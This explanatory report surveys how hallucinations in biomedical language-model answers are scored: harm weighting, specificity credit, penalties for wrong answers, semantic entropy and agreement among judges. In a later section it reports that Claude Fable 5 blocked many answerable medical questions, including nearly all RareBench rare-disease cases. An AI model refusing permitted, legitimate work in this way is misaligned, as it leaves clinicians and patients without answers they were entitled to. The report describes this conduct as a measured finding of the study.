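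The longer the answer, the less a serious error affects its average score across claims. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in answers to general-knowledge questions. For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they deleted the key information instead, the score didn't fall.

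They then had GPT-4o pick out the claims that were vital to answering the question and counted only those. Precision now fell from 72.8% to 48.7% for the falsified answers. But a claim that isn't vital to the question can still cause harm. If a user asks when regulators approved methotrexate, only the year is vital, but if the answer also mentions the dosing schedule, an error there can kill someone.

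Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, weight claims by harm directly, in answers to veterinary questions. A model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. If $w_j$ is the rating of claim $j$ and $v_j$ is 1 when the cited passages support it and 0 otherwise, the score is

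$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}\,(1-v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426 .$$

With this exponent, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose the claims in the methotrexate answer are rated 5 for the dosing schedule and the pregnancy warning, 4 for the liver warning, 3 for the folic acid and the use in arthritis, 2 for the enzyme and the use in cancer, and 1 for the year.

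| Errors in the answer | Factual precision | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year only | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| Wrong schedule only | 0.875 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Kartáč and colleagues tested the method on 4,068 claims, each rated by three veterinary students or practitioners. The experts agreed only moderately about harm (0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because some rated more severely than others. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the experts' combined ratings.

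Weighting did not improve the score above. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation with the experts' weighted score for single passages was 0.776 with the harm ratings and 0.787 without them. Each passage had only about four claims, and if these have similar ratings, the weights largely cancel. The weights helped when Kartáč and colleagues added up the harm ratings of unsupported claims without dividing by the total, raising the correlation from 0.683 to 0.750. They also made it easier to flag passages with a dangerous unsupported claim without many false alarms, which is probably the more useful application.

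This is still limited evidence for severity weighting, because the experts' scores used the same formula. The test shows that a model can reproduce the experts' weighted score, but it doesn't show that the score predicts harm to animals. Kartáč and colleagues also note that nobody has validated the method in human medicine.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study in human medicine, applies weights to recommended actions rather than claims. Experts rate how appropriate each possible action is, and the score counts both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions, so a model is also penalized for leaving out a necessary test. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, so they are not estimates of how much worse a severe harm is for the patient.

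## Scoring vague answers and refusals

A model can make fewer errors without knowing more by giving vague answers or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, writing "September 30" when they could safely write "Sometime in autumn". A score that counts only errors rewards vague answers and refusals. A score that counts only full, correct answers treats both as failures, even when an honest expert could do no better. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much credit to give each.

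### Measuring how specific an answer is

Wysocka and colleagues scored specificity as yes or no, which was good enough for BioGPT's generic definitions, which would fit almost any compound. This works less well for partly specific answers. If the right answer is *Aspergillus fumigatus*, "Aspergillus" has to get the same score as either the full species name or "a fungus", although its specificity is between the two.

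Information content is a finer measure. For a term $c$ in an ontology,

$$\mathrm{IC}(c) = -\log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that a mention picked at random from a large body of text refers to $c$ or to anything the ontology files under $c$. A mention of *Aspergillus fumigatus* also counts as a mention of *Aspergillus* and of fungi, so broader terms have higher probabilities and lower information content.

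The table assumes a body of text with a million mentions of organisms.

| Answer | Mentions (assumed) | Information content | Credit | Credit if the question already says "fungus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fungus | 100,000 | 3.3 bits | 33% | 0% |
| *Aspergillus* | 5,000 | 7.6 bits | 77% | 65% |
| *Aspergillus fumigatus* | 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column divides each answer's information content by that of the right answer. "A fungus" then gets a third of full credit, which is too much if the question was "Which fungus makes this compound?" The last column corrects this by counting only mentions of fungi, so an answer earns credit only for what it adds to the question.

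Information content depends on how common a term is, not on whether the answer is true. *Aspergillus niger* would score as high as *Aspergillus fumigatus* if texts mentioned it as often, so the evaluator has to check the answer first. Alternatively, the evaluator could give a wrong answer credit for the most specific class it shares with the right one. *Aspergillus niger* would then score the same 77% as "Aspergillus", and a model that could identify only the genus would lose nothing by guessing a species.

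Rarity is also an imperfect measure of how specific a term is. An obscure genus that texts mention 50 times has more information content than a famous species, although the species is the more specific answer. Information content is most useful for comparing terms on the same branch of an ontology, as in the table.

### Accepting answers at several levels of detail

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) takes a simpler approach called GRANOLA, which lists several correct answers to each question, from fine to coarse. For "Where did Marcel Gaumont die?", the list is "Paris", "Île-de-France" and "France". An evaluator can count an answer as true if it matches any item and separately record how far down the list the match is. The evaluator would then score "France" as true but coarse and "Lyon" as an error.

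A language model wrote these lists using short database descriptions. The description of Paris said only that it is the capital of France, so the model must have supplied "Île-de-France" from memory. A manual check found all the generated answers correct, but a model could easily make mistakes with less familiar facts.

In biology, evaluators can often take the levels from a taxonomy instead. For the fungus that makes chloromonilicin, the levels would be the species *Monilinia fructicola*, the genus *Monilinia*, the family Sclerotiniaceae and the phylum Ascomycota. BioGPT-Large's answer, "Streptomyces", matches none of them.

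*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a single middle category, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. A partially correct answer scores zero, the same as no answer.

The category is also hard to apply consistently. Under the grading model's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference is 28 million. An answer of "1.5" is incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0, although it is merely incomplete.

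### Rating insight separately from factuality

BioGPT's output about the "wide range of biological activities" of alternariol doesn't name a term in an ontology, so neither method can score it, and people have to rate text like this.

Remy and Demeester (2023), in *Automatic Glossary of Clinical Terminology*, used GPT-3.5 to write definitions of 422,070 concepts from SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology. Language-processing researchers with biomedical expertise then rated 175 definitions from 1 to 5 on three scales, checking the facts in each with several internet searches. One of the scales, insight, measures whether a definition contains what a reader needs to understand the concept.

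| Scale | Average rating | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.78 | 0.61 |
| Insight | 4.69 | 0.60 |
| Fluency | 4.61 | 0.58 |

The raters found no errors in 83% of the definitions, but 13% lacked some of the key elements. Ratings for factuality, fluency and insight were almost uncorrelated, except that the first two together accounted for about 16% of the variation in insight. Remy and Demeester conclude from this that a single overall rating would lose information. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because more than three quarters of the definitions got the top mark on each scale, and ratings that vary so little can't correlate strongly.

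Insight also differs from specificity. One published sample defines "Interferon alfa-2a 3mio iu" as an injected medication that helps the immune system fight certain viral infections and cancer. That may be enough for a patient to understand what the drug is, but the entry is for a particular strength, 3 million international units, and the definition would fit any strength.

The raters counted some vagueness as a fluency problem instead. When the prompt contained too little information about a concept, GPT-3.5 padded the definition with filler, which they marked down as artificial writing.

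The prompts contained each concept's relations from SNOMED CT and were on average four times as long as the definitions. GPT-3.5's task was therefore closer to rewriting a source than to answering from memory, so the high factuality rating doesn't measure how well it knew the concepts.

Remy and Demeester called a definition usable for patients only if it had a factuality rating of 5, an insight rating of at least 3 and a fluency rating of at least 2. Because they set a minimum for each rating instead of averaging the three, a high insight rating couldn't make up for an error. Just over 80% of the definitions passed, a rate they considered far too low for giving the definitions to patients.

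### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns an average of $p$ points and declining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

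| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they can end up choosing a version that guesses more over one that hallucinates less.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a model might get 3 or 4 out of 10 for saying that it doesn't know, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

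Errors in the answer key make the problem worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and in 57% of a small sample of its virology questions. If the key is wrong, a model can earn the point only by choosing a false answer.

### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that answers with confidence $p$ can expect

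$$p - L(1-p)$$

points. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the evaluator sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. If a model is 90% confident, its expected score from answering is $0.9 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ points. At 75% confidence the expected score is zero, and at 60% it is $-0.6$, so the model should decline to answer.

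An evaluator can create the same incentive by awarding $t$ points for declining and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the instruction is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

One recommendation is to state the scoring rule in the question. A sensible penalty varies with the subject, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that the question doesn't state.

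### Penalties on health and biology questions

*AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six domains, including health and science. The models can't search the web, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

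The table shows four models from the original test in November 2025. The scores and the shares of wrong answers are approximate values calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

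Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks last by accuracy but first with a penalty of 3, because it declined so often. That ranking is only illustrative, since nobody told the models to expect such a penalty and they might have declined more if they had known. With the actual penalty of 1, a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked behind only three of the 36 models.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with 79% correct and a score of 67. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the difference between the two sets of scores. These results cover all six domains, and the best model overall may not be the best on health. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but Grok 4 led on the health questions.

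Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, and its score implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%. Small models generally know fewer facts, so it probably did this by declining most questions. A low hallucination rate means that a model rarely guesses, but such a model may not be useful.

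Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They gave 11 leading models questions from three benchmarks, including the medical exam questions in MedQA, and told them that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. A model that is right 95% of the time can reasonably answer everything when the penalty is 1 or 5 points, but when the penalty is 100, it should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

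In tests that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, four leading models declined more SimpleQA questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose. They still answered too often, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

A model that often declines to answer may not be weighing the penalty for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on general-knowledge questions with a stated confidence threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the share. The models were reacting to the wording, so an evaluator needs to vary the threshold as well as offer a way to decline.

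A model's choice of which questions to decline also matters. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gives results for small Qwen3 models on medical exam questions, with and without an option to abstain. In one set-up, Qwen3-14B abstained on 24.0% of questions when given the option, and its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 28.7%. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but it fell by 13. The model therefore seems to have been no better than chance at avoiding questions it would get wrong.

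Another test removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question, so that any choice is wrong. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports how often models choose an option anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often on every benchmark, but it answered 54% of the unanswerable questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of specialist medical questions with images. It answered 17% of those in QuALITY, a reading test. The Qwen models answered at least 90% on every benchmark.

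### Semantic entropy

To decide when to decline, a model or the software around it needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The model's stated confidence is often a poor estimate. In Moon's tests, it was nearly always close to the maximum. Semantic entropy instead measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

1. Ask the question several times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
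2. Group the answers by meaning. A natural language inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share of answers $p_k$ in each group $k$.
4. Calculate the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.

If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy $H$ is zero. The more evenly they are spread over different meanings, the higher it is. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The first and last answers mean the same thing, so the four answers form three groups and the entropy is high.

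Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which organism makes chloromonilicin, naming *Monilinia fructicola* six times, Streptomyces three times and *Aspergillus* once. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_{10} 0.6 + 0.3\log_{10} 0.3 + 0.1\log_{10} 0.1) = 0.39.$$

The maximum for ten answers is 1, when every answer is different. The cut-off determines whether the software should show the most common answer or decline to answer.

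*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies discrete semantic entropy to questions about medical images. The model answers each question 15 times, and the filter discards questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, in a stricter version, above 0.3. The evaluators then recalculate accuracy on the remaining questions.

These cut-offs are more lenient than they may seem. With 15 answers, the entropy can exceed 0.6 only if the answers have at least five different meanings. A question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, can never reach that level. The stricter filter would still keep such a question with nine yes answers and six no answers, because the entropy would be 0.29. A single cut-off therefore filters open questions much more heavily than yes-or-no questions.

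The type of question also affects how stable the answers are. *VIHD* (2026) describes a version of semantic entropy that collects a second set of answers while masking part of the image information. Answers to general questions, such as which imaging method produced the picture, stay much the same, while answers to detailed questions are more likely to change. Vague answers should be stable for a similar reason. A model that always answered that alternariol has many biological activities would have zero entropy, so an entropy-based filter would favour it over a model that attempted more specific answers.

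Grouping can also cause errors. "Aspergillus fumigatus" implies "Aspergillus", but the reverse isn't true, so the two answers go into different groups. A model that gave each answer half the time would appear uncertain even though its answers were consistent. Two names for the same fungus can also be mistaken for different answers. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies unstable grouping as a general weakness, along with random variation from limited sampling. Its method rephrases the question as well as repeating it. More samples reduce the random variation, but each one requires another run of the model, a drawback that *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) notes for this family of methods.

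Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, and this is its most serious limitation. Low entropy shows only that the answers agree, although *HalluScan* (2026) interprets it as a sign of "factual grounding". A model biased towards *Aspergillus* could name it in all 15 answers, which would give an entropy of zero. A false premise in the question can have the same effect, because it influences every answer.

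Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed, a simpler check than semantic entropy that relies on the same idea. The results suggest how common repeated errors are. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, before → after the check | Wrong, before → after the check |
|---|---|---|
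| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the remaining errors were ones that the model made twice. Further samples would expose some of these, but not the errors that a model makes every time. The questions were on general knowledge, so the proportions may differ in biomedicine.

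### When caution costs too much

A high enough penalty for wrong answers prevents most errors, but at some point it removes far more correct answers than wrong ones. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics problems with different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

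The first increase in the penalty nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven correct answers for every error it prevents, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, the model declined every puzzle when the penalty was 20. Mohamadi and colleagues report the same trade-off after training a model on medical questions, including when they tested it on MedQA, which it had not seen in training.

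The penalty formula also assumes that declining is free. A patient with chest pain who gets no answer may wait too long to call an ambulance. If declining costs $b$ points, answering is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{L-b}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 3$ and $b = 1$, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. In an emergency, giving no answer could be almost as harmful as giving a wrong one. The model should then give its best guess, preferably with a warning that it is unsure.

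Models also refuse questions they could answer. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and has since replaced. It refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most of these refusals were system blocks that returned no text, not admissions of ignorance. The three other models tested, two older Claude models and GPT-5, refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks.

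On MedQA, Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and answered 79.7% correctly. It was correct on 96.6% of the questions it answered, slightly more than GPT-5's 96.0% on the full set. The two figures cover different questions, so they don't show which model has more medical knowledge. The refused questions weren't especially hard. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Claude Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

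Claude Fable 5 gave wrong answers to 2.8% of the MedQA questions and GPT-5 to 4.0%, but Claude Fable 5 also refused many questions. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 would score 84 and Claude Fable 5 only 71. Claude Fable 5 would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 14 times the credit for a correct one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 93%.

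The worst result was on RareBench, where a model has to suggest ten diagnoses for a patient with a rare disease. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and when Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt, it still refused about nine in ten of those. The refused cases were often severe metabolic disorders in children. Anthropic's documentation says that an older model takes over when Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, but the study's data showed no sign of this. Users of a product with a working fallback would have seen far fewer refusals.

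Counting all these blocks as honest abstentions would credit the model with caution it had not shown. Genuine abstentions can also mean different things. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes a model that asks for missing information from one that hands the decision to somebody else. If a patient's record lacks a potassium level that the doctor could easily measure, the model should ask for it. If the record is complete and the diagnosis is still unclear, asking for more data only delays the referral. A simple scoring rule would count both replies as abstentions, although only one is right in each case.

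## How reliable human experts and model judges are

Most of the scores described so far depend on a person or a language model deciding whether a statement is true. Wysocka and colleagues used two expert reviewers. Because experts are slow and expensive, many later studies use a model judge instead. Both experts and model judges make mistakes, which affect the measured hallucination rate.

### Measuring agreement

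Researchers usually test reliability by having two people mark the same answers. Suppose two clinicians each check 100 answers for hallucinations.

| | Clinician B: hallucination | Clinician B: none |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: hallucination | 10 | 5 |
| Clinician A: none | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 answers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each clinician finds hallucinations in 15% of the answers. If they had marked at random at that rate, both would have said "hallucination" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would have said "none" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), for a chance agreement of 74.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the chance agreement $p_e$:

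$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = 0.61 .$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Papers often call values above 0.6 "substantial" and values above 0.8 "almost perfect".

Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If the clinicians had agreed on one hallucination and 89 clean answers, and again split evenly on the other ten, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.11. A low kappa can therefore result from careless reviewers or from rare errors. To tell which, readers need the raw agreement and the share of answers given each mark.

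Two variants of kappa appear below. Weighted kappa is for ratings on a scale. Its quadratic version counts a disagreement between "bad" and "good" four times as heavily as one between "bad" and "okay". Fleiss' kappa allows more than two reviewers.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Two cardiologists checking the statement "Raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks" 25 years ago might well both have marked it true, although later drug trials generally didn't support it. Reviewers who rely on the same incomplete database will reject the same correct answers. Disagreement is more informative, because when two people give opposite answers to a true-or-false question, one of them is wrong. The clinicians in the table therefore made at least ten mistakes between them.

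### Clinicians checking answers from textbooks

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave Llama 70B Instruct passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators checked the 5,543 pairs and found hallucinations in 19.7%. The definition of hallucination also covered irrelevant content and failure to follow the instructions.

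How closely the clinicians appear to agree depends on the statistic used. The abstract reports their average weighted kappa for whether an item was valid, which is 0.92, but the table containing that figure also gives a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23 for the same judgements. For relevance to general practice, the average weighted kappa is 0.94 and the Fleiss' kappa is 0.02.

The relevance figure is low because about 98.8% of the items got the top mark. Two annotators giving that mark at random at the same rate would have agreed about 97.6% of the time, and the real annotators agreed 97.1% of the time. The low figure doesn't mean they were bad at judging relevance, because almost none of the items were irrelevant. The higher figures may be averages in which any two annotators with identical marks count as 1.

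The annotators disagreed about validity on only 69 of 1,679 items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 on true-or-false questions, which is good evidence of reliable marking, but about zero on three of the other four question types. Reporting only the 0.92 figure would hide this difference.

In a second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The weighted kappa for the labels was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the type of question. The clinicians hardly agreed on the rankings, which had an average rank correlation between 0.06 and 0.18. They evidently recognised bad answers more consistently than they ranked the eight answers, perhaps because several of the answers were about equally good.

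Each judgement took 2.05 minutes on average. At the $20 an hour that Colelough and colleagues assumed, checking an item cost $0.68 in the first experiment and $2.65 in the second, compared with about $0.28 to generate it. Checking each claim in an answer separately takes much longer. Huang and colleagues split 300 medical answers into about 14 claims each, and at the same speed one person would need about 140 hours to check them all. A specialist physician would also charge far more than $20 an hour.

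### What specialists notice

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge a system's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 answers, then tested the list with ten more scientists. The participants were NASA scientists and engineers, and the system used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, so the error counts are weak evidence about current biomedical chatbots. The kinds of error are more likely to apply to them.

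One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. The team's language-technology specialist noted that the answer lacked detail. The domain expert saw that it omitted the main test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array. In another case, a scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, and the system described their properties and uses. The scientist found that nearly everything in the answer was true but none of it answered the question. A method that scores only factual precision could give such an answer full marks.

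Without prompting, all ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a false author name or DOI, unprompted, and that was after seeing a mistake in their own name. With a checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. Some of the improvement may come from reading the answers a second time.

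Software can look up a DOI in seconds, but it can't easily tell when an answer has left out the most important experiment. It makes sense to have software check names and references first, so that experts can concentrate on whether the answer is right and addresses the question.

### Juries of models

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could replace a physician in checking AI-written hospital discharge summaries. For each of 30 patients, physicians chose three key facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis. Ten models voted on whether each summary contained each fact. Seven physicians did the same, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

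For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' panel was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than a single physician's, and the 95% range for that difference was −0.11 to 0.15. Grolleau and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a jury at most 0.10 worse than a physician. The range extends slightly past that limit, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of less than 0.001.

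A majority vote also has an advantage over an individual reviewer. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A jury can therefore outperform a physician even if none of its members could alone, and the jury here agreed with the panel much more than any single juror did. The comparison is still fair for a hospital whose realistic alternative is one physician.

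A more serious limitation is that the kappas cover only whether key facts were present. A summary that included all three facts but also invented an operation would have passed. The jury separately checked for contradictions of the key facts, and caught a summary that presented a switch between two blood thinners as the start of treatment. But Grolleau and colleagues did not report a kappa for that task, so the 0.81 is evidence that the jury can detect omissions, not hallucinations.

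Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues came closer to testing hallucination detection in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026). Five models from 2023 and 2024 judged whether the original title and abstract supported facts taken from summaries of cancer research, and up to three experts checked a sample. Kappa was 0.67 between the model panel and the human panel, but only 0.43 among the experts and 0.40 among the models.

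These figures don't show that the models were more reliable than the experts. The 0.67 compares two panels and the 0.43 compares individuals, so voting probably accounts for part of the difference. The 0.67 is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from several voting rules. The rule that produced it accepted a fact only if four of the five models did.

Other studies found less agreement between model judges and clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Williams and colleagues found that the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and that juries helped only a little. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

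Disagreement among human experts also limits what these comparisons can establish, because even a perfect judge can't agree closely with two physicians who often disagree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports that on complex reasoning tasks models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

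### Why human-written summaries appeared to hallucinate more

In the oncology study, human-written summaries had a hallucination rate of 40.6%, compared with 9.6% for model-written summaries. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five models labeled it unsupported by the title and abstract. The rate therefore measures whether summaries are faithful to the abstract, not whether they are factually correct.

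True background knowledge therefore counted as an error. For example, someone explaining a prostate cancer trial to the public might add that the prostate is a gland below the bladder, which is true and helpful but probably not in the abstract. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that such additions explain much of the difference. Because the rate includes true background as well as false statements, it doesn't measure how often the human writers were wrong.

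The two sets of summaries also differed in purpose and subject. People wrote plain-language summaries of 121 papers from the PLOS journals and *eLife*, and models wrote scientific summaries of papers on prostate cancer. A plain-language summary has to explain the abstract rather than restate it as a scientific summary does. The human writers may also have included true findings from the full paper that were missing from the abstract. A fair comparison would have people and models write plain-language summaries of the same papers, with judges checking them against the full text and general medical knowledge.

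The rates also depend on the voting rule. The rule that agreed best with the experts rejects a fact if at least two of the five models object, so using it would raise both percentages.

### Errors planted by a model

Another way to test judges is to give them answers with known errors. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts. They gave the model Qwen2.5-14B each question with its correct answer and source text, and told it to write a similar but wrong answer of nearly the same length.

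Three smaller models then received the right and wrong answers together and picked the one that seemed correct. A wrong answer was labelled easy to detect if one model picked it, medium if two did, and hard if all three did. A natural language inference model also checked that the wrong answer differed in meaning from the right one. If five attempts produced no suitable wrong answer, the researchers kept the attempt most similar to the correct answer and labelled it easy, so a few of the answers kept this way may actually be correct.

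The table shows how well models detected the wrong answers, measured by F1.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4o with the source text | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Nine other general models, average | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.412 | 0.533 |
| The same nine with the source text | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.784 |

The source text helped far more than medical training did. Four models fine-tuned for medicine averaged 0.522 without it, slightly below the general models.

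The scores without the source text are worse than they look. The weakest judges had a precision of about 0.5, which suggests that about half the answers they were shown were wrong. A program that flagged every answer in such a set would score 0.67, higher than GPT-4o scored on the hard answers. Three of the nine general models had also been used to sort the answers by difficulty, so those three were bound to score poorly on the answers labelled hard.

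Giving the judges a "not sure" option raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 0.619 to 0.762 and gave a definite verdict on 27.9%. Each model's two scores therefore cover different sets of answers. An evaluator could send the uncertain cases to an expert, but with GPT-4o the expert would have to read about two thirds of all the answers.

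These planted errors probably don't resemble natural ones. About 76% of the wrong answers are classed as "misinterpretation of question". Pandit and colleagues illustrate this category with a question about whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis, answered with a statement that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in the immune system. Their example for "incomplete information", another 12%, is "Penicillin kills bacteria." Both answers are true, so they are not hallucinations in the sense this report uses. Only 49 of the 10,000 answers contain fabricated evidence, so MedHallu can hardly measure how well a judge detects it.

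Planted errors also arise differently from natural ones. Qwen2.5-14B started with the correct answer and changed it to produce a wrong one, while a chatbot usually makes an error because it lacks the fact. A judge with similar training may lack the same fact, which would make natural errors harder to detect. For example, a judge that also associates antibiotics with Streptomyces might accept the false claim about chloromonilicin. However, Pandit and colleagues selected wrong answers that had fooled at least one model, which should make the planted errors harder to detect than average.

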